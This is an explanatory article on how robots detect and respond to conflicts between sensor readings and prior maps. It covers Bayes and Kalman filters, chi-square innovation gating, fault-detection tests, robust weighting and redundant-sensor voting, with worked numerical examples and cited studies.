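# Conflicts between perception and prior maps in robots: how to detect them and respond safely

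## What is a conflict between perception and a prior map, and what can cause it?

Most mobile robots use a stored description of their workplace to estimate where they are and plan where to go. This description is a prior map, a term that covers any account of the world the robot had before its current sensor reading. Eventually, a reading will contradict the map. For example, a delivery robot's map of an office building might show an open doorway halfway along a corridor. When the robot drives up, its depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever is in front of each pixel, detects an obstruction a metre ahead, where the map shows free space.

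If a robot detects an obstruction where its map shows an open doorway, somebody may have closed the door. Or the robot may be two metres further along the corridor than its software estimates, and the obstruction is a wall that the map shows correctly. Planning another route makes sense if the door is shut, but if the position estimate is wrong, the new route would start from the wrong place.

Sensors are never exact, so a measured distance nearly always differs a little from the one the map predicts. A conflict is a difference too large to be ordinary noise, and either the measurement or the map could be wrong.

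### The kinds of prior map

A geometric map records where surfaces are. It may be an architect's drawing or an occupancy grid, which divides the floor into small cells and marks each one free or filled. *Markov Localization for Mobile Robots in Dynamic Environments* (Fox, Burgard and Thrun, 2011) describes two museum tour-guide robots, Rhino in Bonn and Minerva in Washington, that used geometric maps to work out their positions. For each candidate position, the software traced a line through the map to the nearest obstacle and compared that distance with the measured one.

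Driverless cars use a lane-level road map. Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, maps lane markers, stop signs, curbs and crosswalks before its cars start work in a new area, then matches the map with live sensor data to find each car's exact position. Waymo (2020) also stressed the benefit of knowing in advance what the road ahead looks like. Such a map carries rules as well as shapes, so every curb can be in the right place while the map is wrong about which lanes are open. (Closed freeway lanes were among the reasons for two Waymo safety recalls reported by Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.)

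Robots that handle things need to remember objects too. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, describe object memories and scene graphs (networks of objects and the relations between them) that keep track of what the camera no longer sees. An entry is stale if it was right when the robot stored it but no longer matches the world, and the robot has to revise it. In one test in *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (2026), a book is moved from a bed to a box and then to a desk, and a robot that goes back to the bed fails.

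The remaining kind of prior is stored in a neural network's weights rather than in a map file. A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements, and it can learn during training to expect objects in particular places. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues tested six such models after swapping the requested object with another one in the scene. Five closed the gripper almost exclusively where the object had stood during training. The sixth usually did the same, but it reached the moved object in 42 of 200 attempts. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), the experimenters removed the target, a bottle of salad dressing, from the scene, and the model still went through the grasping motion. These learned expectations function like a map, but they have no entries to look up and correct, and there is no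 separate prediction that a program could compare with the camera image.

### Predict, compare, update

Where there is an explicit map, the comparison usually happens inside a state estimator, the program that keeps track of the robot's position. It runs a loop. From the last position estimate and the latest motor command, it predicts where the robot should be now. With the map, it works out what the sensors should report from there. It compares this with the actual reading, and then it raises the probability of positions that fit the reading and lowers the rest. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the general form, the Bayes filter. With the map $m$ written in explicitly, it is

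$$b_t(x) = \eta \; p(z_t \mid x, m) \int p(x \mid x', u_t)\, b_{t-1}(x')\, dx'$$

Here $x$ is a possible position of the robot at time $t$, $x'$ is a possible position one step earlier, $u_t$ is the motor command and $z_t$ is the sensor reading. The belief $b_t(x)$ assigns a probability to every possible position. The integral is the prediction, the term $p(z_t \mid x, m)$ measures how likely the reading is from each position, and $\eta$ rescales the result so the probabilities add up to one.

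In the textbook's example, a robot starts at the 2 m mark in a hallway and drives half a metre forward. Wheel slip gives that movement a standard deviation of 0.1 m, so the estimator puts the robot at about 2.5 m. On the map, the next door is 2.4 m ahead of that position. The range sensor, whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 m, also reads 2.4 m, so perception and the map agree.

Now suppose that someone has parked a trolley in the hallway and the sensor reads 0.9 m. The innovation, the measured value minus the predicted one, is −1.5 m. If the starting position was exact, the two sources of noise combine to a standard deviation of about 0.11 m, so the reading is more than thirteen standard deviations from the prediction, which is a clear conflict. The chi-square test uses this kind of ratio to decide formally when to raise an alarm.

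The formula treats the map as given and the position $x$ as the only unknown, so the filter can account for a short reading only by moving its estimate of the robot's position closer to the mapped door. A Kalman filter, the version of this loop that represents every uncertainty as a bell curve, would shift its estimate from 2.5 m to 3.7 m if nothing screened the reading first. It would also report a standard deviation of under 5 cm, smaller than before the trolley appeared, even though the robot is still at 2.5 m. The only sign of a problem is in $\eta$, whose reciprocal is the probability that the filter assigned to this reading before it arrived. That probability was tiny, but the rescaling removes it from the final estimate.

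Fox and colleagues use the term "static world assumption" for the premise that the robot's location is the only thing in the environment that systematically affects its readings. They relaxed this assumption by including in their sensor model some probability that a reading came from an obstacle missing from the map, and they tuned the model on eleven million pairs of expected and measured distances. The model coped with an open door or a passer-by but failed when visitors crowded round the robot. A ring of people a metre away looks much like a ring of walls, so the robot quickly lost track of its position. They judged that a fixed allowance for unmapped obstacles is not enough once more than half of the readings are corrupted.

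### Six explanations, six responses

Besides a wrong position estimate, a conflict has at least five possible causes. The world may have changed, or the map may have been wrong from the start. The sensor may be faulty, or the perception software may have misread good data. Someone may also be attacking the robot. Telling these causes apart matters because the right response to one can do damage if the real cause is another.

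If the world has changed, the robot should act on the reading and revise the map if the change will last. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Evolve*, tested this on a humanoid robot in a working office where people moved objects. In trials with relocated objects, the robot succeeded 94% of the time when it revised its object memory on the spot, compared with 12% when the memory was fixed. Revising a road map can also help other vehicles. Waymo (2016) described cars that reported detected changes to a mapping team, which then updated the map for the whole fleet. A person standing in a doorway is also a change in the world, but the robot should not add them to the map because they will soon be gone.

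Keeping an outdated map can be worse than having none. In *When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), language models navigated a simulated 8-by-8 grid of ice and holes. The model received a correct listing of the current grid and a remembered claim about each of the 64 cells, about 14% of which were out of date. GPT-4o, now an old model, fell into a hole in 74.4% of runs with the memory and 28.0% without it. The test used a text-only toy world, but poor sensing is unlikely to explain the result because the model had the true state of every cell in each run.

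A conflict can also occur because the map was wrong from the start. To the robot, this looks much the same as a change in the building, but waiting will not help, and every robot with a copy of the map has the same error. These errors usually come from architects' drawings. According to *Tightly Coupled SLAM with Imprecise Architectural Plans* (2024), most methods that localise a robot with such drawings assume that the builders followed them precisely. Builders don't always do so, and a small construction error is easy to confuse with a small error in the robot's estimated position.

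*When to Trust the BIM* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes precisely how a mismatch between a building and its model can be confused with an error in the robot's position estimate. (A BIM, or building information model, is a detailed digital model of a building as designed.) For example, a robot that can see only one room may find it 20 cm from its place in the model. Either the builders put the room in the wrong place, or the robot's position estimate is 20 cm off. The laser scan and the estimated position are identical in both cases, so no method can be right in both, and more scans of the same room won't change that. Seeing a wall outside the room can help the robot tell the two cases apart. If the robot "corrects" a model that was right, it corrupts the model for everyone who uses it. If it shifts its position estimate to fit a model that was wrong, it drives to the wrong place,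 and the construction error is hidden because the scan now lines up with the model. The paper's method therefore leaves the model unchanged while several explanations still fit, and relies on the robot's own motion tracking in the directions where those explanations disagree.

When a robot is mislocalised, it needs to find its position again, and the map needs no change. In the extreme case, called the kidnapped robot problem, somebody picks up the robot while it is running and puts it down elsewhere. *Predictive and adaptive maps for long-term visual navigation in changing environments* (2026) points out that a robot which adds new visual features during a localisation failure puts them in the wrong positions and breaks that part of the map. Ignoring the conflicting readings is no better. One of the filters that Fox and colleagues built for the museum crowds used only readings that made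 the robot more certain of its current position. This works while the position estimate is right, but when it is wrong, the filter can discard the readings that would have exposed the error.

When a sensor is faulty, the map and the position may both be fine, and the robot should stop relying on that sensor. What it should do next depends on the fault. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults of cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar by origin: hardware, environment, calibration, embedded software, and combinations of these. A dead laser diode needs a technician, but a new sensor would see no better through fog, so the robot has to wait for it to clear. Faults can also be hard to distinguish from the effects of ordinary operation. In the office trials of Jiang and colleagues, the humanoid's swaying walk blurred its camera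 images enough to suggest changes in the room that had never happened, and the system had to screen these out before updating its memory.

Later processing can also misinterpret correct sensor data. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) classifies both algorithmic errors and physical malfunctions as perception faults, and notes that a fault early in the processing chain spreads to later stages. For example, if the depth camera measured the doorway correctly but a later program mistook a reflection in a glass door for a solid object, replacing the camera wouldn't help, though running a different algorithm on the same image might.

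An attack can imitate any of these. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lidar error that could come from an adversary's laser pulse or an unlucky reflection. Perception fails in the same way in both cases. A stray reflection isn't deliberate, so a second look from another angle will probably clear up the error, but an attacker may be prepared for that second look.

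### The doorway in numbers

In the office doorway example, a robot could use Bayes' rule to weigh some of these explanations against each other. It multiplies each explanation's prior probability (how likely it was before the reading) by the chance that it would produce an "obstructed" reading, then divides each product by the sum of all the products. The numbers here are made up for illustration, and for simplicity they cover four cases and assume that exactly one of them holds.

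Suppose this door is closed 5% of the time, the robot is mislocalised 1% of the time, the camera is faulty 0.1% of the time, and all is well the remaining 93.9% of the time. The probability of an "obstructed" reading is 95% if the door is closed, 50% if the robot is mislocalised or the camera is faulty, and 0.2% if all is well, because of noise.

The products are 0.0475 for the closed door, 0.005 for mislocalisation, 0.0005 for the camera fault and about 0.0019 for "all well", which sum to about 0.0549. The probability that the door is closed is therefore 0.0475/0.0549, or about 87%, so the robot should look for another route.

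In another case, the same robot with the same camera faces a door that is closed on only one in 2,000 visits. The probability removed from "door closed" is added to "all well".

| Explanation | Chance of an "obstructed" reading | Prior, door often closed | Posterior | Prior, door rarely closed | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All well | 0.002 | 0.939 | 3% | 0.9885 | 25% |
| Door closed | 0.95 | 0.05 | 87% | 0.0005 | 6% |
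| Robot mislocalised | 0.5 | 0.01 | 9% | 0.01 | 63% |
| Sensor fault | 0.5 | 0.001 | 1% | 0.001 | 6% |

Mislocalisation is now the most likely explanation, at about 63%, and the sensible response is to stop and work out where the robot is. The reading is the same in both cases, and only the assumption about how often the world changes is different. With these numbers, a closed door becomes more likely than mislocalisation when the door is closed more than about 0.5% of the time, or once in 190 visits. Probably few operators know how often their doors are closed to that precision. The static world assumption sets the prior for a closed door to zero, which puts mislocalisation at 67%.

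In the bottom two rows, mislocalisation is ten times as probable as a sensor fault both before and after the reading, at both doors. An "obstructed" reading is equally likely under either explanation, so it cannot change their relative probability. Similarly, a scan of a single room cannot show whether the room or the robot is misplaced. Distinguishing mislocalisation from a sensor fault requires a different kind of observation, such as a look at a wall that the map places somewhere distinctive.

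The table has no row for attacks, and it is hard to assign them a prior probability. Someone could in principle count how often doors close and cameras fail. But an attacker chooses when and where to act, and could fake an obstruction at a door that is often shut, where it would look like an ordinary closed door.

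## How does a chi-square test flag an implausible sensor reading?

The trolley in the hallway produced an innovation of more than thirteen standard deviations, which is obvious without a formal test, but most conflicts are subtler. A chi-square test compares the innovation with the error expected from the filter's uncertainty. It also works for readings with several numbers, such as a GPS position.

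### From the innovation to a threshold

A Kalman filter already holds everything the test needs. The matrix $P$ is the covariance of the predicted state $\hat{x}$, which means that it records how uncertain the predicted position is. $R$ is the covariance of the sensor noise $v$, and $H$ converts a state into the reading that the sensor should give there. If the true state is $x$, the sensor reads $z = Hx + v$, and the innovation is

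$$\nu = z - H\hat{x} = H(x - \hat{x}) + v$$

The innovation therefore contains two errors, one from the prediction and one from the sensor. The filter assumes that they are independent, so their covariances add up to the innovation covariance:

$$S = HPH^\top + R$$

The normalised innovation squared, or NIS, is

$$\text{NIS} = \nu^\top S^{-1} \nu$$

For a reading with a single number this is just $\nu^2/S$, the squared number of standard deviations. The trolley scores about 180. (The square root of the NIS is the Mahalanobis distance, which can also score the internal features of a neural network.)

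If the filter's assumptions hold, the innovation follows a bell curve with mean zero and covariance $S$. Multiplying it by $S^{-1/2}$ turns its $n$ components into $n$ independent numbers, each with mean zero and variance one, and the NIS is the sum of their squares. The chi-square distribution with $n$ degrees of freedom is by definition the distribution of such a sum. Its mean is $n$, and its upper tail supplies the thresholds:

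| Numbers in the reading | 95% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 6.63 |
| 2 | 5.99 | 9.21 |
| 3 | 7.81 | 11.34 |

A filter with a 99% gate rejects any reading whose NIS is above the right-hand figure. If several demanding assumptions hold, it rejects 1% of sound readings. The models of the robot's motion and of the sensor must be correct, the noise must be Gaussian and uncorrelated over time, and $P$ and $R$ must match the real errors.

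The right threshold depends on the number of components in the reading. In *FusionCore*, a software package that combines a robot's motion and position sensors, Kharwar (2026) criticises an older package, robot_localization, for leaving this choice to its users, who set a limit on the square root of the NIS. A limit of 4 suits a three-number position but is far too loose for a single heading angle.

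Testing several numbers together can also hide a fault in one of them. Suppose one component of a three-number reading is off by three standard deviations and the other two by about one each. The NIS is then about 9 + 1 + 1 = 11, which passes the 99% gate of 11.34, although the bad component would fail its own gate of 6.63 if tested alone. *NIR-EKF* (2026) therefore tests the components one at a time and discards only those that fail, which takes computation proportional to the number of components.

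### A wall at ten metres

Suppose the map places a wall 10.0 m ahead of the robot's estimated position. The variance of that prediction is 0.04 m² (a standard deviation of 20 cm), the sensor's variance is 0.01 m² (10 cm), and the sensor reads 9.2 m. The innovation is −0.8 m and $S$ is 0.05 m², so the NIS is 0.64/0.05 = 12.8. That is well above the threshold of 6.63, so the filter rejects the reading.

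Suppose the robot has driven for a while without seeing a landmark, and the variance of the prediction has grown to 0.25. $S$ is then 0.26, the NIS is about 2.5, and the filter accepts the same reading. A rejection therefore means only that the reading is implausible given the map and the current position estimate.

The second robot then moves its position estimate 77 cm towards the wall. If the robot had drifted, it needed this correction. But if the sensor measured the distance to a cabinet in front of the wall, the estimate is now wrong, as it was with the trolley, and the next reading of 9.2 m will match the wrong estimate almost perfectly.

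The test's power also depends on $S$. With the smaller variance, a 99% gate flags an object 80 cm in front of the wall on about 84% of readings, compared with about 16% with the larger variance. Because the gate can miss real discrepancies, a system that has to guarantee its accuracy also needs protection levels, which bound the error that can go undetected.

$S$ has no term for errors in the map. If an engineer knows that the builders may have put the wall 20 cm from where the drawing shows it, the simplest remedy is to add 0.04 to $S$. The NIS in the first case then drops to 7.1, which is still just high enough to reject the reading. Gammelli and colleagues recommend the same kind of inflation when a sensor's exact position and angle on the robot are unknown.

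### False alarms, and tests over time

A 99% gate has a 1% false-alarm rate, so if a sensor reports ten times a second, the gate rejects about 360 of its 36,000 valid readings every hour. These rejections hardly matter if the filter skips each one and uses the next reading, but they would be intolerable if each one stopped the robot.

One remedy is to wait for several rejections in a row. If successive innovations are independent, two consecutive rejections happen by chance with a probability of about 0.01², which is roughly four times an hour, and three in a row happen about once in 28 hours. Waiting delays detection by one or two readings. The independence assumption is optimistic, because a misplaced wall gives nearly the same innovation every time the robot observes it.

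Small, persistent errors are easier to detect by averaging the NIS over several readings, because most individual readings pass the gate. Suppose a badly calibrated sensor in the first wall example always reads 30 cm short, while other sensors keep the position estimate from following it. This error is 1.3 standard deviations, so a 99% gate flags only about 11% of the readings, but the average NIS rises from 1 to 2.8. The sum of $N$ independent NIS values follows a chi-square distribution with $N$ times as many degrees of freedom, so the 99% threshold for the average of 15 single-number readings is 2.04. A 15-reading window would detect this fault more than 80% of the time.

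The average can also be too low, which a gate does not detect. *Real-time Estimator of Actuator Control and Health (REACH)* (2026), about an eel-inspired soft robot, compares the windowed average with an upper and a lower limit. An average above the upper limit indicates that the filter is biased, and an average below the lower limit indicates that its estimated uncertainty is too high. In *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation*, Pavlasek, Walsh and Forbes (2021) divide the average by the number of components, so a consistent filter scores close to one for any sensor. They add that a high score can also occur when the filter's estimated uncertainty is too low.

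Squaring the innovation throws away its sign, and the sign is useful evidence. Random noise makes a sensor read long about as often as short, whereas a miscalibrated one errs the same way every time. A cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps the sign. To watch for short readings, it updates a running total

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} - \frac{\nu_t}{\sqrt{S_t}} - k\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $g_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ pulls the total back to zero while the sensor is sound. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 8$, the 30 cm fault would trigger an alarm after about ten readings, or one second, and false alarms would come about twice an hour, again assuming independent innovations.

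Neither method helps much if the filter follows the faulty sensor. Each accepted reading pulls the estimate slightly towards the error, so the next innovation is smaller and the innovations never add up to a detectable error. A slow enough drift can pass all these tests, and an attacker can exploit this. Comparing readings that are further apart in time helps. *Robust Dead Reckoning* (Harr and Schaefer, 2018) describes a test in an Opel car that moved earlier satellite position fixes forward using the car's own motion sensors, then checked the latest fix against them. Landmarks from the digital map were kept out of the position estimate because the car was collecting data for a new map, and errors in the old map could have affected the new one.

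### A fault detector for robot teams

*Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (Cline, Macaranas and Farzan, 2026) combines several of these ideas in a detector whose prior is the expectation that each robot will make progress on its task, rather than a map. The measurement is the fraction of the task completed so far. A Kalman filter tracks this fraction and its rate of change, and the detector applies a chi-square test to the NIS over a window of 15 samples.

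Three more rules supplement the test. A stall rule flags a robot whose estimated progress stays close to zero for a set number of samples, even if its NIS is normal. This rule is needed because one version of the filter predicts that progress will continue at its recent rate, so once a robot has been stuck for a while, the filter predicts no progress and the measurements match. An uncertainty rule suspends new fault declarations when $P$ grows too large, for example because a robot has lost its radio link. A debounce rule requires a run of consecutive triggers before a robot becomes "suspect", a longer run before it becomes "faulty", and a run of clean samples before it moves back towards "healthy".

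The tests simulated four robots at ten samples a second. The detector declared a fault 11 samples after one robot's measurements became noisier, and 8 samples after another robot's progress rate developed a constant error. It was less accurate for small faults, with 47% accuracy when the noise was a third above normal and 93% only when it was 46% above. Detecting lost communication took tens of samples. The stall rule caught an immobilised robot within four samples, but a rule that fast can also flag a robot that has paused on purpose, so operators have to tune it for each task.

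### Down-weighting instead of rejecting

A hard gate gives full weight to a reading just below the threshold and discards one just above it. Many estimators instead give a reading less weight the more suspicious it is.

*Monocular Navigation Relative to Unknown Spacecraft Using a Transformer-Aided Kalman Filter* (2026) does this for image-based estimates of rotation and direction of movement. If the NIS is above the 99% threshold, the filter multiplies the measurement covariance by the ratio of the NIS to the threshold. In the first wall example, that nearly doubles the sensor's variance, and the estimate moves 54 cm instead of 64 cm. The rule protects better against gross errors. A reading 5 m short would shift the estimate by 4 m without the rule, but by only 25 cm with it. With the rule, no single reading could shift the estimate by more than about 58 cm.

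Down-weighting is better suited to isolated bad readings than to an object that stays in place, such as a parked trolley. Even when down-weighted, ten consecutive readings that are 5 m short would shift the estimate by about 2 m if nothing else corrected it, whereas a hard gate would reject them all.

Robust losses apply the same idea when a program fits a whole trajectory and map at once. Ordinary least squares minimises the sum of squared errors, so one very inaccurate measurement can dominate the fit. In Gammelli and colleagues' algorithm for this problem, a robust loss weights each measurement according to the size of its error, and the program recalculates the weights every time it improves the fit. The widely used Huber loss gives a weight of 1 to errors up to a limit, often 1.345 standard deviations, and reduces the weight in inverse proportion to the error beyond that. The 9.2 m reading,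 at 3.6 standard deviations, would get a weight of 0.38.

Harr and Schaefer mention Suenderhauf's switchable constraints, a method that adds a switch variable $s$, between 0 and 1, to each doubtful measurement. The optimiser chooses the switches together with the robot's positions, minimising $s^2 r^2 + \phi(1-s)^2$ for a measurement with normalised error $r$. The second term penalises switching a measurement off, and $\phi$ sets the size of the penalty. For a given error, the best setting is $s = \phi/(\phi + r^2)$, so a large error turns the measurement nearly off. If later evidence reduces the error, the optimiser turns the measurement back on, whereas a Kalman filter with a gate keeps no copy of the readings it rejects.

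### When the filter rejects the truth

A filter is overconfident when $P$ is smaller than its real error. Its gate is then too narrow, so it can discard the readings that would correct its estimate, as the museum robots' filter could.

A filter can easily become overconfident by using one wrong map entry repeatedly. Suppose a robot standing still takes 100 readings of a wall that is 30 cm from its mapped place. The filter treats the readings as independent evidence, so it reports a standard deviation of about 1 cm while its position estimate is 30 cm off. Then the robot turns to a wall that the map shows correctly. The innovation is 30 cm, $S$ is 0.0101 m², and the NIS is 8.9, so a 99% gate rejects a good reading. Gammelli and colleagues warn about this kind of double counting whenever several measurement streams rely on the same map.

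If the filter rejects every reading, $P$ grows with each prediction and the gate slowly widens. In the first wall example, suppose the 9.2 m reading was right and the position estimate was 80 cm off. If the variance grows by 0.0001 m² per reading (a standard deviation of 1 cm), the filter will reject correct readings for about 47 seconds. If other readings keep $P$ small, it may reject them indefinitely.

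In *PadLoc*, Bookhahn and Neumann (2026) report this weakness in their own method for locating a moving sensor on a floor plan. The method tracks up to ten candidate positions and gates new matches against the leading one. If the leading candidate is wrong, the gate can reject the correct match. Growing uncertainty may let that match back in later, but recovery isn't guaranteed. They keep the gate because the method does much worse without it. On the longest indoor runs with a depth camera, adding the gate and a related check against the robot's measured motion raised the success rate from 42% to 90%.

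A long run of rejections should therefore trigger a reset, but there are two opposite ways to reset. *KFNet* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2020) resets the estimate. Its neural network works out where each pixel of a camera image lies in a known scene and combines this with its estimate from the previous frame. Pixels that fail a 95% test get infinite uncertainty, so the next frame relies only on its own image. When the experimenters cut a section out of each test video, so that the camera seemed to jump, errors quickly returned to normal with the test but persisted without it.

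After ten consecutive rejections of a position from visual mapping, Kharwar's package resets the sensor's frame of reference by realigning the visual map with the filter's current estimate. This is right if the visual system has lost track and started a new map, but if the filter was wrong, realigning removes the evidence of its error. The number of rejections is the same in both cases, so deciding whether to realign requires other information, such as whether the visual system reported a restart.

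### Heavy-tailed noise

Real sensors produce large errors far more often than a bell curve predicts. Kharwar compared his package with robot_localization on twelve recordings of a Segway robot driving around a university campus, each 55 to 92 minutes long. The GPS data had a stated standard deviation of 3 m. The error exceeded by 5% of the fixes ranged from 10 to 53 m depending on the day, and on the worst day 1% of the fixes were off by more than 235 m.

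With the stated figure of 3 m, a 99.9% gate on a two-dimensional position rejects anything more than about 11 m from a confident prediction. Kharwar reports that robot_localization rejected so many fixes that, in some recordings, it ran on wheel measurements alone most of the time. In one of these recordings, its typical error was 269 m, compared with 12 m for his package, which raises its noise estimate when innovations are larger than expected. On a day with better GPS, the two packages had similar errors, at 11.5 m and 9.7 m.

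A more tolerant filter can instead accept bad fixes. On another recording, the GPS dropped out for 211 seconds and then returned 105 fixes that were 720 to 840 m from the true position. Kharwar's package had widened its gate during the outage, so it accepted them, and its error reached nearly 800 m before it recovered. The stricter filter rejected them, and its error over the whole run was 10.6 m, against 98.3 m for Kharwar's package.

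Kharwar proposes rejecting any fix that implies a speed above a limit such as 20 m/s. He calculates that the false fixes implied about 3,400 m/s, but a jump of 720 m in 211 seconds is only 3.4 m/s, which would pass. To catch the false fixes, the limit would have to be close to the Segway's actual speed of about 1.5 m/s, or the check would have to measure the jump over a much shorter time.

An alternative is to estimate the noise separately for each measurement. *Reformulating AI-based Multi-Object Relative State Estimation for Aleatoric Uncertainty-based Outlier Rejection* (2026) takes the covariance from the neural network that produced the measurement, and can also reject a measurement when the network's estimated uncertainty is high. Both uses depend on that estimate being accurate.

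### Matching a reading to the wrong landmark

To calculate the NIS, the filter must first match the reading to a particular wall or door on the map. The correct match is usually uncertain, and a common rule is to choose the landmark that gives the smallest NIS. In a corridor with identical doors every 3 m, a robot whose position estimate is off by 3 m along the corridor will match each door to its neighbour. Every innovation will then be close to zero, so the test will not flag the error.

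Bookhahn and Neumann found a similar problem on a construction site. On one floor, the builders had put up partition walls that were missing from the plan. Even with the sensor placed at its true position, only 12% to 17% of the wall points it detected were near a wall in the plan. In one recording from that floor, a wrong location fitted the plan at least as well as the true one in 41% to 100% of the failed attempts, depending on the variant of the method. In those cases, no threshold on the score can accept the true location and reject the wrong one.

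A low NIS can be misleading even without confusion between landmarks. In a simulated drone-tracking system, *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026) reports an average NIS of 0.55 instead of the expected 3, which suggests an overcautious filter. But the simulation also provided the drone's true state, and the equivalent statistic for the real error averaged 23.3 instead of the expected 4, so the filter was badly overconfident. Changing the assumed sensor noise could not fix both figures, because it moves them in the same direction. A robot in the field has no access to its true state, so it would have only the misleading NIS.

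### Gating distorts its own check

Engineers often check a filter by averaging the NIS of the readings it has used. The average should equal the number of components, so 2 for a two-number position. In December 2025, a mathematical result showed that this check is biased whenever the filter has a gate. Or (2025), in *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters*, points out that the gate removes the largest values, so the ones left over no longer follow a chi-square distribution. For a two-number reading and a gate that accepts a fraction $p$ of sound readings, their mean is

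$$2\left(1 + \frac{(1-p)\ln(1-p)}{p}\right)$$

This average is 1.685 for a 95% gate and 1.907 for a 99% gate, even when nothing is wrong with the filter. Choosing the best match among several candidates lowers it much further. With a 95% gate and all candidates drawn from the distribution of valid readings, the average is 0.91 for two candidates and 0.19 for ten.

The bias does harm when a program uses the average NIS to tune the filter. Because the average is 1.685 instead of 2, the program reduces the assumed sensor noise. This shrinks $S$ and narrows the gate, so the filter rejects more good readings. In Or's simulations, a filter tuned this way with a 95% gate settled on a noise level 0.80 times the true one. Dividing each accepted NIS by the expected shrinkage (0.842 for this gate) brought the noise level to 1.04 times the true one. The average position error was also lower with the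 correction (4.1 versus 4.9), although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

Combining a gate with automatic tuning is common. *Mobility-Aware Localization in mmWave Channel* (2025), for example, uses a 99% gate and rescales the assumed noise whenever the windowed average drifts from its theoretical value. If the window contains only accepted readings, that theoretical value is about 5% too high for a two-number measurement. Kharwar's package limits the resulting error by letting tuning raise the assumed noise above the configured value but not lower it below that value.

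## Can redundant sensors settle a disagreement by voting?

When a gate rejects a reading, either the sensor or the filter's prediction may be wrong, and the NIS is the same in both cases. A second sensor that measures the same quantity provides a comparison independent of the filter. With three or more sensors, a program can also take a vote.

### Two sensors, then three

Suppose two laser rangefinders on a robot face the same wall, and one reads 10.0 m while the other reads 7.5 m. If each has noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm, their difference has a standard deviation of 14 cm, so a gap of 2.5 m can't be noise. At least one sensor is wrong, but the two numbers don't show which.

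The Boeing 737-800 compares two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wing. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls. Aerossurance's *AOA Anomalies on Successive Transavia Boeing 737-800 Flights (F-GZHO)* quotes the rule that a warning appears when the sensors differ by more than 10° for at least ten seconds. The pilots then know that a sensor is faulty but not which one, and a smaller error never triggers the warning.

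Suppose the robot has a third rangefinder, which reads 10.1 m. Under a two-out-of-three rule, the program compares each pair of readings with a tolerance, say 40 cm, keeps the pair that agrees and discards the 7.5 m reading. The rule can be ambiguous when more than one pair agrees. If the readings are 10.0, 10.3 and 10.6 m, the middle one agrees with both of the others, but the outer two differ by 60 cm.

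Mid-value selection avoids the problem by sorting the readings and using the middle one. For 7.5, 10.0 and 10.1 m the result is 10.0 m, whereas the average would be 9.2 m. One faulty sensor can never push the result outside the range of the two sound readings. If the faulty reading is below both, the result is the lower sound reading, and if it is above both, the result is the higher one. If it falls between them, it becomes the result but is still within their range. With three sound sensors, the middle value is slightly noisier than the average, with a standard deviation of 6.7 cm compared with 5.8 cm.

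A monitor usually runs alongside the selection of the middle value and drops any sensor that stays too far from that value for a set time, such as one second. Once one of three sensors is dropped, the program can't resolve the next disagreement between the remaining two.

Both schemes assume that the sensors measure the same thing, which is hard to ensure when they are mounted in different places. Raab and Fezans (2024), in *Measuring the Angle of Attack*, analysed flights of an Airbus A320 belonging to DLR, the German Aerospace Center. When the aircraft pitched at nearly 10° per second, the angle of attack at the sensor near the nose differed by about 1° from the angle near the aircraft's centre of gravity. On a robot with three lidars, a person behind a pillar may be visible to only one of them, and a majority vote would then discard the correct detection.

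Stopping when any sensor reports an obstacle can therefore be better than voting. Suppose three sensors with the same view each miss 1% of obstacles and report a false one in 0.1% of checks, and their errors are independent. A two-out-of-three vote misses 0.03% of obstacles and gives a false alarm in three checks per million. Stopping on any report reduces the misses to one in a million but raises the false alarms to 0.3% of checks.

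### How many units does a vote need?

A robot needs $2f+1$ sensors to outvote $f$ faulty ones. The $f+1$ working sensors are then a majority even if all the faulty ones agree, and the middle value always lies within the range of the working sensors' readings. With only $2f$ sensors, the faulty half could tie the vote.

This count assumes that every computer that tallies the votes receives the same readings. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease showed why that assumption can fail. A faulty device may put a borderline signal on a shared wire, which one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. If the other sensors are evenly split, two working computers running the same voting program will reach opposite results.

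The computers can guard against this by exchanging the values they received, but one sensor and two computers are not enough. Suppose computer A receives "clear" from the sensor, and computer B reports that it received "blocked". Either the sensor sent them different values or B is misreporting, and A receives the same messages in both cases.

A third computer solves the problem. Each computer holds three reports of the sensor's value, its own and one from each of the others, and takes the majority or the middle value. If the sensor is faulty, all three computers hold the same set of reports, so they choose the same value. If one of the computers is faulty, the other two each hold two correct copies. Four units can therefore tolerate one fault, and in general $f$ faults require $3f+1$ units, counting the sensor. Fewer are enough if every unit, including the sensor, signs its messages with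 a signature that a faulty unit can't forge, because B then couldn't misreport what the sensor sent.

| Behaviour of a faulty unit | Units needed for $f$ faults | One fault | Two faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sends nothing | $f+1$ | 2 | 3 |
| It sends every listener the same wrong value | $2f+1$ | 3 | 5 |
| It sends different listeners different values | $3f+1$ | 4 | 7 |

The exchange makes the computers agree, but it can't make the value correct. As Lamport and colleagues point out, an important input also needs several separate sensors. (An attacker can corrupt several at once, and there is a limit to how many a robot can lose before its true state is unrecoverable.)

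### The arithmetic of shared causes

Suppose each of three sensors fails with a probability of $p = 0.0001$ in any given hour. There are three possible pairs, so the probability that at least two fail in the same hour is about

$$3p^2 = 3 \times 10^{-8}$$

or 3 in 100 million. A single sensor would fail about 3,000 times as often.

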